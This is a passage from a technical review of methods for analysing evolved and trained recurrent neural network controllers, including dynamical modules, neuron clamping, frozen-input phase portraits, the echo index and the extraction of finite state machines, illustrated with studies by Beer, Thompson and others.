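With a weight of 10, the rounding makes the predicted phase about 4% too short. With a weight of 5.2, the target is just above the threshold and the predicted phase is 31% too short. With a weight of 5.1, the true target is 4.95, which is below the threshold, so the next phase never begins and the rhythm stops, although the formula predicts a slow, regular rhythm. Using the measured output of 0.97 avoids the error in this example. But no measured output is perfectly constant, and a phase that ends close to its target is still sensitive to any remaining drift.

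The starting state y_0 is another source of error, because a neuron's output can be constant while its state is still changing. For example, a neuron with a bias of 0 may fall from 0 towards −10 during one phase. After one time constant its state has reached only −6.3, but its output is already below 0.002. If the neuron then rises towards 10, it reaches a threshold of 0 after 0.49τ. An analyst who assumed that it had settled at −10 would predict 0.69τ, about 40% too long. To avoid this error, the analyst has to carry every neuron's state over from one phase to the next, even when its output was constant.

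A neuron that excites itself while it switches needs a different calculation. Its equation still contains only one moving quantity, so the time from one state to another is an integral that a computer can easily evaluate:

$$t = \tau \int_{y_0}^{y_{th}} \frac{dy}{J - y + w\,\sigma(y + \theta)}$$

With a self-connection of 20, a bias of −10 and a start at −7, the neuron takes about 5.1τ to reach its midpoint if J is 7, but only 2.2τ if J is 10. At J = 7 it spends most of that time near y = 7, where the old stable state has just disappeared and the rate of change is still close to zero. A circuit can therefore produce a long phase with ordinary time constants if one module barely destabilizes the next.

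### When transitions overlap

The duration formula assumes that the switching neuron's input has already jumped to its new value when the phase begins, but in a CTRNN the upstream neuron also takes time to switch. If the upstream neuron's output rises exponentially from 0 to 1, and the target is again 10 and the threshold 5, the equation can still be solved exactly.

| Time constant of the upstream rise | True time to reach the threshold | Error of the 0.69τ prediction |
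|---|---|---|
| 0.01τ | 0.70τ | 1% too short |
| 0.1τ | 0.80τ | 13% too short |
| τ | 1.68τ | 59% too short |

When the upstream rise is fast, the extra delay is roughly equal to its time constant, and an analyst could add it. When both neurons change at the same pace, no constant input value describes the phase, and the two belong in one module. The analyst then has to study two changing states together, which is harder than studying one but much easier than studying five. If all the neurons in a circuit are changing at once, the only module is the whole circuit, so the method doesn't simplify it. The method also doesn't help with a neuron that always operates on the slope of its response function, like the one in the Sussex controller whose output hovered around the boundary between two motor speeds.

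Despite the overlap, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher could decompose the ten best evolved walking circuits of each size, thirty in all, into dynamical modules. Single-neuron modules were common, and the researchers could assign some of them a specific role. However, fast walking may favour neurons that switch sharply and fully, which the approximation requires. Success with the best walkers is therefore weaker evidence about mediocre circuits or about tasks that call for graded movements.

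The modules often changed within a single cycle, so a neuron might switch together with one partner in one phase and with another later. No fixed diagram of boxes and arrows can represent such a circuit. The analyst needs to list the members of each module in each phase and work out the constants again for every phase.

A dynamical module also does not necessarily have its own function. Performance rose with the number of interneurons, but Beer, Chiel and Gallagher concluded that, without other constraints, there is no compelling reason to expect larger circuits to divide neatly by function. Their circuits varied widely in wiring and parameters, but the same general principles applied to them. They explained this by degeneracy, meaning that many sets of parameters produce the same dynamics, many dynamics the same behaviour, and many behaviours the same fitness. They also had to analyse the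 leg's mechanics to relate the neurons' activity to walking, because the modules alone were not enough.

### Command neurons

An analyst who treats a neuron as constant can test the assumption by clamping that neuron in the running agent. If the neuron's small fluctuations during a phase don't matter, clamping it for that phase should leave the behaviour intact. Clamping it for the whole trial is a more drastic test, because this also removes its large changes. When the neuron has only two normal values, clamping it at each in turn shows how each value affects the agent.

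*Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 1999) does this with agents that search for food on a 30 by 30 grid. The grid has 250 items of poison scattered across it and 30 items of food in one 10 by 10 corner. An agent has 150 steps, and its fitness is the number of food items it eats minus the number of poison items, divided by 30. It senses only its own cell and three cells ahead, and cannot tell food from poison until it stands on the item. Some agents also sense their coordinates. The networks have 15 to 50 neurons, and all except the sensory neurons output either 0 or 1.

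Successful agents had two ways of moving. They explored by going straight ahead and mostly ignoring items to the side, and they grazed by turning to inspect nearby items and staying in a small area. In each successful agent, recordings showed a neuron that was active far from the food and silent near it. This correlation did not prove that the neuron controlled anything, since its activity might have depended on the agent's location without influencing its movements. The team therefore clamped it, and measured the behaviour over 2,000 trials in each condition. These are the results for one agent of each type:

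| Agent | Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turns towards items at its side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without position sensor | Free | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| | Clamped active | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| | Clamped silent | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |
| With position sensor | Free | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| | Clamped active | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
| | Clamped silent | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |

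With the neuron clamped active, the agents explored wherever they were. They found the food zone quickly, but took four times as long as normal to return after leaving it. With the neuron clamped silent, they grazed everywhere and took about twice as long to find the zone. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues called the cell a command neuron, after single nerve cells in animals that trigger a whole pattern of behaviour.

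The two modes are more distinct in the agent with the position sensor, which turned towards 37.7% of the items at its side when grazing and only 4.9% when exploring. The agent without the sensor turned towards 30.1% when grazing and 17.1% when exploring. Its command neuron still changes the odds of a turn, but "exploring" is a rather loose name for a mode in which it turns towards so many nearby items.

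Clamping the neuron showed how it affected behaviour but not what drove it, so the team moved the food. In agents with a position sensor, the neuron was still silent in the old corner, and fitness fell almost to zero. In agents without one, the silent region moved with the food because eating silenced the neuron. Fluctuating input from the rest of the network eventually pushed it above its threshold again, and a strong connection to itself then kept it active until the next meal. The neuron therefore worked differently in the two kinds of agent, despite having nearly the same activity map and the same response to clamping.

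Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested their account of this memory by replacing the neuron's output with a simple random rule while the rest of the network ran as usual. Under the rule, eating always silences the neuron. It becomes active again with probability p on each step when the agent senses a wall, and with probability q on other steps. The best values of p and q gave a fitness of 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. This small gap is real, since each score is an average of 5,000 trials with a standard deviation below 0.003. The team attributed the gap to variations in the switching probability that the rule ignores.

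In one agent with an especially simple network, they also clamped each interneuron in turn at its average output, a value that a binary neuron never takes in normal operation. Only clamping the command neuron significantly affected fitness. The network then seemed to reduce to direct connections from sensors to motors, plus a command neuron that adds a fixed set of weights to the motor neurons' inputs when it is active. The remaining interneurons could be treated as one constant input. This is the same idea as J in a dynamical module, with one value for grazing and another for exploring.

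But the reduced network would not work if someone built it. The other interneurons jointly produce the fluctuations that turn the command neuron back on after a meal. If any one of them is held constant, the rest still fluctuate enough to do this, but holding all of them constant removes the memory. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues pointed this out and offered the reduction only as a first approximation to how the switch works.

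When they moved the food zone from a corner to the middle of the grid, agents evolved to explore along diagonals. These agents again seemed to switch between two modes, but no single command neuron was responsible.

### Clamping cells in an evolved chip

The interneurons raise the question of how many parts of a network can be held constant at the same time. Adrian Thompson had already faced this question with an evolved electronic circuit in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He evolved the configuration of a real chip, whose cells can each perform a simple logical function and connect to their four neighbours. Evolution could use a block of 10 by 10 cells. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones (1 kHz and 10 kHz) and 0 volts for the other.

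The circuit had no clock, and a signal passed through a cell in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times shorter than the periods of the tones. After 5,000 generations, the best circuit separated the two tones without visible error. Its wiring had many feedback loops, and Thompson could not tell from the diagram how it worked, or even which cells it used.

He began by tracing every path that led to the output, and removed all other cells and wires from the diagram. About half of them were left. A path on the diagram doesn't prove that a cell matters, however, so he then ran a search on the chip itself. A program picked a random cell, clamped its output at 0 or 1 at random, and measured the circuit's fitness. If performance dropped, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place and went on to another cell. It gradually built up a large set of cells that could all be held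 constant together.

The working part of the circuit was 32 cells. The other 68 could be held constant without affecting the behaviour, but they were not necessarily useless, because a clamped cell still supplies a fixed 0 or 1 to its neighbours. The result of such a search can also depend on the order in which the program tries the cells, since each accepted clamp changes the circuit in which it tests the next one. Thompson ran the search several times to guide his choice of the final set.

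Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output in the wiring diagram, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Clamping those in the top left corner caused only stray pulses in the output or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one in the bottom right ruined the performance, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis of the circuit traced their influence to timing. The cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose delays are crucial, and changing those delays in a simulation disturbed the output in a similar way.

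An analysis based only on the diagram would have discarded these cells. Clamping revealed their effect because Thompson did it on the physical chip, where a cell can influence its surroundings in ways the diagram doesn't show. A simulated CTRNN has no such hidden effects, because its equations include every influence of one neuron on another.

The automatic search had a weakness that does carry over to simulated agents. Clamping any single cell in the top left corner lowered the fitness by less than the search could detect, even though the search measured fitness for longer than evolution had. The program therefore clamped these cells one after another, and once all of them were clamped, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson had to test these cells by hand, watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp in case an occasional spike appeared.

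## Freezing sensory input to draw a phase portrait

The reduced equations for a dynamical module hold only while the network's external input is steady. In an agent that moves and senses, that input changes constantly. The network can then pass through the same state twice and leave it in different directions, so it has no fixed phase portrait.

An analyst can instead freeze the input at its value at each moment and work with a series of instantaneous phase portraits. The series can explain a rhythm even when no single portrait contains a cycle. For example, the self-exciting neuron with a self-connection of 20 and a bias of −10 loses one of its two attractors when its input goes above about 6.1 or below about −6.1. If the input moves slowly back and forth between 7 and −7, the neuron keeps switching on and off.

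Gallagher and Beer (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents*, described a rhythm like this in a simulated one-legged agent that walks to where an object is about to land. Two motor neurons swing the leg, and sensors feed its angle back to them. The changing angle moves the pair of neurons from one resting state to another, through a range in which the circuit has several stable states. Their account is qualitative, but it shows the appeal of the method, since a few portraits containing only resting states can explain how the leg swings.

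### An agent that catches circles

The fullest use of the method is the analysis of the agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. Beer gave this agent a round body, 30 units across, that moves left or right along a line while one object falls towards it at a speed of 3. The object starts up to 50 units to either side. Circles are 30 units wide, and diamonds have sides of 30 units, so they are 42.4 units wide from corner to corner.

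The agent's eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the sensory neuron for that ray receives an input that is stronger the closer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and to two motor neurons. The network has 14 neurons in total, and its left and right halves are mirror images. If x is the object's horizontal position relative to the agent, the motor neurons change it at the rate

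$$\dot{x} = 5\,\big(\sigma(s_{13} + \theta_{13}) - \sigma(s_{14} + \theta_{14})\big)$$

where s₁₃ and s₁₄ are the states of the motor neurons and θ₁₃ and θ₁₄ their biases. When both have the same output, the agent stands still. Fitness depended only on the horizontal distance between agent and object at the end of the fall, which had to be small for circles and large for diamonds.

The evolved agent first centres any object in its view and then moves from side to side beneath it. With a circle, these movements get smaller until the agent stops under it. With a diamond, the agent eventually moves well away. Beer tested objects of many shapes and found that the agent mainly responds to width. It caught objects narrower than about 33 units and avoided most wider ones. For no obvious reason, it also caught many objects about 40 units wide.

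### The velocity map

To find out what drives these movements, Beer separated the agent from its surroundings. He fixed an object at one position, which determined the seven sensory inputs, and calculated the equilibria of the 14 neurons for those inputs. There were no cycles, so at every position the network would eventually settle at a stable equilibrium. Only the two motor outputs affect movement, so he reduced each equilibrium from 14 numbers to one, the horizontal velocity those outputs would produce. He repeated this for every position in the field of view, producing one map for circles and another for diamonds.

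Each point on a map belongs to one of four types of region. In centring regions, the final velocity brings the object towards the midline of the agent's view, and in avoidance regions it takes the object away from it. In some regions the final velocity is zero. In the rest, the network has more than one stable equilibrium, so the final velocity also depends on the network's earlier state.

Straight lines separate many of the regions, because the input jumps when an edge of the object meets a ray. The most important region lies on the midline, at heights where the object covers the middle five rays. There the inhibition that reaches the interneurons outweighs the excitation, and the final velocity is zero. Beer traced the map back to particular neurons by drawing a separate map of the movement due to each of four interneurons. The sum of the four closely matched the full map for circles. A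 close match was not guaranteed, because the effects of sigmoid neurons are not generally additive.

Beer then drew the agent's actual paths over the maps. In circle trials, centring regions repeatedly turn the object's path back towards the midline, until it enters the zero-velocity region and stays there. Diamonds are wider, and their avoidance regions are larger and reach higher up. Where a circle's path turns back for the second time, a diamond's path touches the top of an avoidance region, and the agent only pauses before moving further away.

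The maps also explain a confusing result about when the agent decides. Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. As he made the swap later, the outcome switched several times between catching and avoiding, as if the agent kept changing its decision. On the maps, a swap replaces one set of regions with another while the path is still moving, and the outcome depends on where the path is and what state the network is in.

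### Further peaks for wider objects

The agent's unexpected catches at a width of about 40 led to the analysis's best-known prediction. Beer first plotted the paths of whole trials without freezing any input, using the object's position, its height and one interneuron's output as axes. The paths formed two bundles, one for objects that started on the left and one for those that started on the right. The bundles crossed at the midline three times, and for circles they merged at the fourth meeting, producing a catch.

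As the object became wider, everything in the bundles happened earlier in the fall. The bundles then missed each other at the fourth meeting and the agent avoided the object. At a width of about 40 they merged at their third meeting, which explained the unexpected catches. Beer reasoned that still wider objects should make them merge at the second meeting and then at the first, producing two more peaks of catching. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide, far wider than any in the agent's evolution, and found one peak between about 47.7 and 54.5 and another that began at about 59.

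The velocity map explains why the peaks occur and roughly where they start. The agent catches an object if the path crosses the midline well inside the zero-velocity region. The top of this region is at the height

$$y_{top} = \frac{m_6\,w}{2}$$

where w is the width of the object and m₆ is the slope of the sixth ray. If the seven rays are evenly spaced, m₆ is about 5.7, so the top rises from about 85 for an object 30 units wide to about 120 for a full-sized diamond. As the object widens, the region moves up through the points where the path crosses the midline, and each crossing in turn becomes a place where the agent can stop.

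In circle trials, the crossing that leads to a catch lies on average 13.6 units below the top of the region. Beer assumed that the other crossings need the same depth. For a crossing at height y_k, catching should then begin at a width of

$$w_k = \frac{2\,(y_k + 13.6)}{m_6}$$

He reported that the widths calculated in this way were fairly accurate for all three unexpected peaks.

This is a success for the frozen-input method, but the map supplies only the position of the region. The crossing heights and the depth of 13.6 both come from the agent's movements under changing input. In the paper, Beer had also already located the peaks when he calculated these widths, so the earlier test of whether the peaks existed at all was stricter. A simpler prediction does follow from the map alone. Its outermost parts are avoidance regions for both shapes, so the agent should avoid any object that starts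 far enough to the side, and the agent does avoid such objects.

The peaks probably reflect this agent more than its task. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a student paper at MIT, Fitzpatrick evolved new agents for the same task, with a wider field of view. All of them relied on object width in some way, but the agent he analysed in detail approached only objects about 20 to 30 units wide and moved away from objects of every other width he tried, up to 60.

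### The agent lags behind the map

The map gives the velocity the agent would reach if its input stopped changing. But the object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving, so the equilibrium usually moves before the network reaches it, and the agent's actual velocity lags behind the velocity on the map. For example, the outermost paths pass through an avoidance region near the top, but so briefly that the network has no time to respond and the region has little effect.

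This lag causes the scanning. The agent is still moving when it reaches the midline, so it overshoots and has to turn back. Beer called this "neuronal inertia". An agent whose velocity always matched the map would instead slow down as the map's velocity fell to zero. Neuronal inertia explains how the agent can scan an object held at a constant height, although the network has no cycle for any fixed input. The network, the agent's movement and its changing view produce the oscillation together.

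Beer tested the role of the lag by shortening the interneurons' time constants. Faster neurons stay closer to their equilibria, so this change should make the map a better description of the agent. But the agent became much worse at telling circles from diamonds. The controller had evolved to depend on this lag, so an agent that followed the map closely would fail at the task the map is supposed to explain.

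The map also fails to distinguish between paths that enter the same region and end differently. Beer followed four trials through the zero-velocity region on the midline:

| Trial | Inside the zero-velocity region | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Typical circle | The velocity briefly changes direction, then settles at zero | Caught |
| Circle from an unlucky starting position | The velocity changes direction more strongly, and the object leaves the region before the network settles | Avoided by mistake |
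| Typical diamond | The object crosses so quickly that the network barely moves towards equilibrium | Avoided |
| Diamond from an unlucky starting position | The network heads for equilibrium faster and more directly than for a typical circle | Caught by mistake |

In all four trials the region has a stable equilibrium with zero velocity, and the agent would stop if it had enough time. The trials differ in the state of the network when the object enters and in the sequence of positions that follows.

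To explain these outcomes, Beer went back from the map to the instantaneous portraits. At selected moments he calculated the whole path the network would take if its input froze, including the transient, and showed how the real path kept moving from one of these paths to the next. The map simplifies the behaviour by keeping only the attractors, which also distorts it. Using the full portraits recovers what the map leaves out but loses the simplification. Following each portrait for a short enough time before changing to the next reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly, because this is how a computer simulates the network.

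### The size of the error

A single neuron without a self-connection is enough to calculate how large this distortion is. Suppose its input rises and falls smoothly with amplitude A and frequency ω, in radians per unit of time:

$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + A \sin \omega t$$

With the input frozen at time t, the neuron's only attractor is A sin ωt. This is the frozen-input prediction. The real neuron, once any effect of its starting state has died away, follows a smaller and later wave, y = GA sin(ωt − φ). Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

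$$\omega\tau G \cos(\omega t - \varphi) + G \sin(\omega t - \varphi) = \sin \omega t$$

The right-hand side equals sin φ cos(ωt − φ) + cos φ sin(ωt − φ), so the two sides match at all times only if ωτG = sin φ and G = cos φ. Dividing one condition by the other gives the lag, and the gain follows from it:

$$\varphi = \arctan(\omega\tau), \qquad G = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \omega^2\tau^2}}$$

The difference between the prediction and the real state is itself a wave, with an amplitude of ωτ/√(1 + ω²τ²) times A.

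| ωτ | Gain | Lag | Largest error, as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 6° | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 27° | 45% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 71% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 84° | nearly 100% |

The frozen-input method therefore needs ωτ to be much smaller than 1, so the network must respond much faster than its input changes. Even at ωτ = 0.1, the predicted state can be wrong by a tenth of the input's amplitude. Nearly all of that error arises because the neuron's state lags behind the prediction, whose amplitude is almost exactly right. For slow input, the lag is close to one time constant, so an analyst can correct most of the error by comparing the neuron's present state with the attractor it had a time τ earlier.

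Delays add up in a network. A signal in Beer's agent passes through a sensory neuron, an interneuron and a motor neuron. If each were a simple neuron with ωτ = 0.1, the total lag would be 17 degrees. With ωτ = 1 it would be 135 degrees, and the motor neuron's activity would be changing in the wrong direction much of the time.

Feedback can make the lag much longer than the neurons' time constants suggest. The self-exciting neuron with a self-connection of 3 recovers from small displacements with a time constant of 4τ, so an input with ωτ = 0.1 produces a lag of 22 degrees instead of the 6 degrees expected without feedback. With a self-connection of 3.9, the recovery time is 40τ and the lag is 76 degrees. Checking the timescale condition therefore requires comparing the speed of the input with the network's slowest recovery near the attractor, which can be calculated from the eigenvalues there.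 Recovery slows as an attractor approaches the point where it disappears, so frozen input is least reliable near the changes of most interest in the series of portraits.

### One attractor and two behaviours

A network may also appear to have no memory in a series of portraits, even when the agent clearly depends on memory. Buckley, Fine and colleagues (2008) deliberately evolved such networks in *Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour*. Their simulated agent had to approach a series of lights using a single light sensor, which the experimenters sometimes moved from the front of its body to the back. The agent received no signal about the move and could not drive backwards, so it had to steer differently for each sensor position. In 70 attempts, networks without internal state never got past the first stage, in which the sensor stayed at the front.

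When evolution could choose any four-neuron CTRNN, three of 50 runs succeeded. Each of the three successful controllers had two attractors. When the team removed the sensory input during a trial, the network settled at one attractor if the sensor was at the front and at the other if it was at the back. An analyst would expect frozen portraits to show this pattern, with one attractor for each behaviour.

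In another 50 runs, the team set all biases to zero, which made the all-zero state an equilibrium, and rejected any network in which this equilibrium was unstable. Two runs succeeded. Because the stability test does not rule out other attractors, the team also started both networks from many random states, and each network always settled at the same point. Each also had only one attractor under any constant input in the range the agent experienced. Yet the agents steered in two distinct ways, and their neural states followed two separate bundles of paths around the single attractor.

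The environment kept the two bundles apart. After the sensor moved, the old way of steering took the agent away from the light. This changed the input, which moved the network's state into the other bundle. Slow neurons may also have helped, since time constants could evolve up to about 148 and each light lasted only 40 to 60 time units. A frozen portrait shows where the state would go if the input stayed fixed for a long time, which never happened in these trials.

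Controllers with one attractor also succeeded in larger networks. With ten neurons, 60% of the runs with the stability constraint succeeded, compared with 28% of the unconstrained runs. Half of the successful unconstrained controllers stayed within a single basin of attraction during the task, so they would always have settled at the same attractor. Buckley and colleagues suggested that some tasks may still need several attractors, particularly if the agent has to remember something for a long time without reminders from its surroundings.

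### Cutting the closed loop

Beer wrote that the method can be mathematically rigorous when the agent's dynamics are much faster than its sensory input, but that the two timescales overlap considerably in his agent and in many animals. He defended the method because it often gives a great deal of qualitative insight even then, as long as the analyst goes on to study the transients. He also had a more basic reason for separating agent from environment. The picture of the two bundles describes what the whole system does, but it does not show what the nervous system and the falling object each contribute.

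The objection is that some behaviour exists only in the closed loop, and that speed alone does not protect the analyst from missing it. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* contains a clear example. The network has to push a mass to a target and keep it there, but it senses only the mass's position, not its velocity. Early in training, the network simply pushes against the displacement. In the simplified linear model of this stage, the recurrent weights are zero and the push is s times the position, with s negative. The position x and velocity v then change from one step to the next according to

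$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + s\,x_t$$

The eigenvalues of this combined system are 1 ± √s. For s = −0.04 they are 1 ± 0.2i, with a magnitude of 1.02. The mass swings back and forth, and the swings grow by 2% a step, reaching about 2.7 times their original size in a 50-step trial. If an analyst holds the position constant, the network reaches its equilibrium in a single step and stays there. The frozen portrait is completely accurate, without lag, but it does not show that the swings are growing. In this model the swings die away only once the network has learned to estimate velocity, and that change appears in the eigenvalues of the combined system.

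The frozen description is still useful here, because combining it with the equations for the mass recovers the growing swings, as in the calculation above. Freezing the input causes trouble when the analyst treats the network's attractors as an account of behaviour without reconnecting them to the body. Beer reconnected them by drawing real paths on his maps.

Fitzpatrick studied his agent's controller without cutting the loop between agent and environment. He briefly perturbed each interneuron at different times while the agent was dealing with a diamond, then let the trial continue. Perturbing three of the five interneurons made little difference at any time. Perturbing the other two could make the agent catch the diamond, but only during a limited period, close to the one in which the agent still responded to a change of shape. This method shows when the behaviour is sensitive and to which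 neurons, but not how the network became sensitive. When Fitzpatrick tried to trace the cause backwards, he found that the activity of every interneuron was correlated with the object's width. Beer's separation of agent and environment was meant to avoid this kind of difficulty.

### Keeping the input as it is

Mathematicians have also extended the idea of an attractor to systems whose rules change over time. In these systems, a stable response is a whole path through time that attracts nearby paths under a given sequence of inputs. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) defines a network's echo index as the number of stable responses it has. A network with an index of 1 typically ends up on the same path whatever its starting state, while a network with an index of 2 can keep one bit of information about its past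 even as the input varies.

For the self-exciting neuron with a self-connection of 20, this count can differ greatly from what frozen portraits suggest. Suppose the neuron's input is 8 sin ωt. Around every peak the input exceeds 6.1, so the frozen portrait has only the upper attractor, and around every trough it has only the lower one. An analyst relying on these portraits would conclude that every peak and trough erases the stored bit.

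This is correct for a slow input, with ωτ = 0.1. The input stays above 6.1 for about 14τ, so the neuron has plenty of time to switch on, and the neuron switches off again in the next trough. It ends up on the same path whatever its starting state, so the echo index is 1. With ωτ = 1, the input is above 6.1 for only 1.4τ. A neuron that starts in the lower state rises to only about 5.8 before the input falls again, so it never switches on. By symmetry, a neuron that starts in the upper state never switches off. The echo index is therefore 2 and the neuron keeps its bit, even though both inputs pass through the same frozen portraits.

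Ceni and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a network that updates in steps and has several attractors keeps several stable responses if its input is weak, but only one if its input is strong enough. The number of stable responses can therefore change with the input while the weights stay fixed. They point out that this could cause errors when a trained network receives input unlike its training input.

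The echo index solves only part of the problem for an evolved agent, because it takes the input sequence as given. Two copies of Beer's agent with slightly different neural states move differently and so receive different inputs. To include that effect, the analyst has to add the body and the object to the equations. The complete system then has fixed rules and an ordinary phase portrait, but for Beer's agent that portrait has 16 dimensions, and it contains no equilibria or cycles because the object is always falling.

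### Frozen input in trained networks

Researchers now use frozen input mostly on trained networks. The standard search for equilibria goes back to the work of Sussillo and Barak. As *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) sets it out, the analyst fixes the input x and looks for network states h that minimize

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

where F calculates the network's next state. If q is zero, the state is an equilibrium. If q has a small minimum above zero, the state is a slow point, where the network changes very little from step to step. The eigenvalues of F's derivative at each point then indicate whether nearby states approach it or move away.

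In many of these studies, the task holds the input constant, so freezing it distorts nothing. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), for example, concentrates on memory delays, when the network receives only a constant signal and has to retain information from earlier input. A search from 1,000 network states in each delay period finds slow points, where the memory would drift only gradually. Evolved agents rarely have such periods of constant input.

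Even under constant input, a network with internal noise, like the Sussex controllers of 1993, never comes fully to rest. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) therefore uses the average state near an attractor, and shows that noise can shift this average away from the noise-free equilibrium. An analyst who freezes the input and leaves out the noise may look for the resting state in the wrong place.

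A network may also have equilibria that it does not use. In one common task, a network receives two noisy signals and a fixed cue indicating which one to add up. Trained networks usually store the running total along a line of equilibria, with one line for each cue. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a network that solved the task differently. It had unstable equilibria but did not use them directly to store the total. After finding an equilibrium, the analyst therefore still has to show that the network's activity depends on it during the task.

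Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, measured a much larger network's lag behind its moving equilibria. The Continuous Thought Machine has 4,096 neurons and classifies a still image in 50 steps, repeatedly selecting which parts of the image to attend to. At each step, Hannagan froze the image features, the network's running memory and its recent history, then repeatedly updated the neurons, which stopped changing in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. Hannagan found no second attractor in another 3,456 attempts from different starting states.

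The network's actual state was an average of 41.4 from the current attractor, but only 5.9 from the attractor of the previous step. A single step takes the state most of the way to an attractor, but by then the attractor has moved. This resembles the simple neuron that follows slow input about one time constant late. The comparison is limited because Hannagan froze parts of the network's own memory along with the image, so the attractors are not states where the complete network would come to rest.

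Hannagan also ran a test that separates two effects of freezing. The network's state determines where it looks next, so it has its own feedback loop. When he fixed the signal that directs attention at its first value, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 48.0%. This removed both the changes in the signal and its dependence on the image. When he instead supplied the signal recorded at the same step for a different image, the signal still changed over time but no longer responded to what the network was seeing, and accuracy was 67.5%. Most of the drop from freezing therefore came from holding the signal constant, and much less from cutting the feedback. An analyst could make the same comparison in an evolved agent by replaying sensory input from one trial during another. The result might well differ in an agent like Beer's, where the lag and the feedback produce the scanning together.

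## Summarising a circuit as a finite state machine

Frozen-input portraits are easiest to use when the input jumps between a few fixed values, because the analyst then needs only one portrait for each value. In that case the analyst may also be able to summarise the network as a finite state machine, by dividing its continuous range of states into a few groups and listing how each input moves the network from one group to another.

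### What a finite state machine is

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, define the standard kind by a finite set of input symbols, a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states and a transition function δ. If w_t is the input symbol at step t, the new state is

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, w_t)$$

A finite state machine's next state depends only on its current state and the current input symbol. The machine accepts a sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. A controller must also choose actions, so *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) uses Moore machines, in which each state has an associated action.

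For example, a machine with two states can track whether a sequence of 0s and 1s has contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each 1 switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

Two states are equivalent if they lead to the same outputs for every possible later input. Merging all equivalent states produces the minimal machine, which is unique for a given behaviour apart from the names of its states.

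### The food-learning task

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, extracted a finite state machine from an evolved CTRNN. Their simulated agent meets two kinds of food, one with an "up" smell and one with a "down" smell. Only the up food is edible in environment A, and only the down food is edible in environment B. The agent can open or close its mouth, but it cannot sense which environment it is in, so it has to infer this from the reinforcement that follows each action.

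A trial starts with 10 time units of smell. During the next 10 units, after the smell has gone, the mouth should be open for edible food and closed for inedible food. After a delay of 8 to 10 units, the agent receives reinforcement for 10 units, and 16 to 24 units later the next trial begins. If E is the error of the mouth's position, from 0 to 1, the reinforcement is

$$R = 1 - 2E$$

Keeping the mouth closed for inedible food earns +1, as does eating edible food. The environment can change between trials without warning, which makes one mistake unavoidable. The fitness formula therefore excludes the first trial and the first one after a change.

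An agent that ignores either the smell or the reinforcement can score at most 50% on random sequences. Evolution easily got stuck on such strategies, so the team trained the circuits in stages, starting with every possible sequence of two trials and ending with sequences of eight.

The connection weights stayed fixed during an agent's life, so the circuit could store what it learned only in the states of its neurons. The team started with six neurons, and 8 of 12 evolutionary searches succeeded. In the best circuits one or two neurons were often saturated, which suggested that fewer would be enough. The team then evolved new, smaller circuits rather than removing the saturated neurons. Eight of 10 searches succeeded with three neurons and 7 of 10 with four. Going from six neurons to three cut the number of evolved parameters from 60 to 21 and let the team plot the circuit's whole state in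 three dimensions. However, the resulting explanation applies to a new circuit, not to a simplified version of a six-neuron one.

Phattanasri and colleagues tested the best three-neuron circuit on 500 sets of all 1,024 possible ten-trial sequences of two smells, with one change of environment in each sequence. It scored 99.97%. Sequences during evolution had never exceeded eight trials, so the circuit had not merely adapted to particular sequences. It also succeeded on a sample of longer sequences of up to 50 trials.

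The team also evolved circuits with connections whose weights changed during the agent's life. Only 2 of 15 searches with six neurons succeeded, and the best circuit scored 95.4% on ten-trial sequences. Its weights changed about as fast as its neurons, so they acted more like extra neurons than a slow record of experience. To extract a finite state machine from this circuit, an analyst would have to group states described by 36 numbers, six for the neurons and 30 for the weights.

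### One bit in two basins

Reinforcement can take any value from −1 to 1, and each value has its own phase portrait. Phattanasri and colleagues treated it as exactly +1 or −1. This is a close approximation for the best circuit, whose score of 99.97% implies a reinforcement of about 0.9994 after a typical correct action. It would be a poor approximation for a circuit that opened the mouth only halfway.

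Smell and reinforcement never overlap in a trial, so five portraits are enough: no input, up smell, down smell, positive reinforcement and negative reinforcement. The circuit has two attractors when it receives no input, the up smell or positive reinforcement, and only one when it receives the down smell or negative reinforcement.

The agent's memory of which environment it is in depends on the two attractors in the portrait without input. Each attractor has a basin of attraction, the set of states from which the circuit moves towards it. The agent acts as it should in environment A if the circuit's state is in the right-hand basin between trials, and as it should in environment B if the state is in the left-hand basin.

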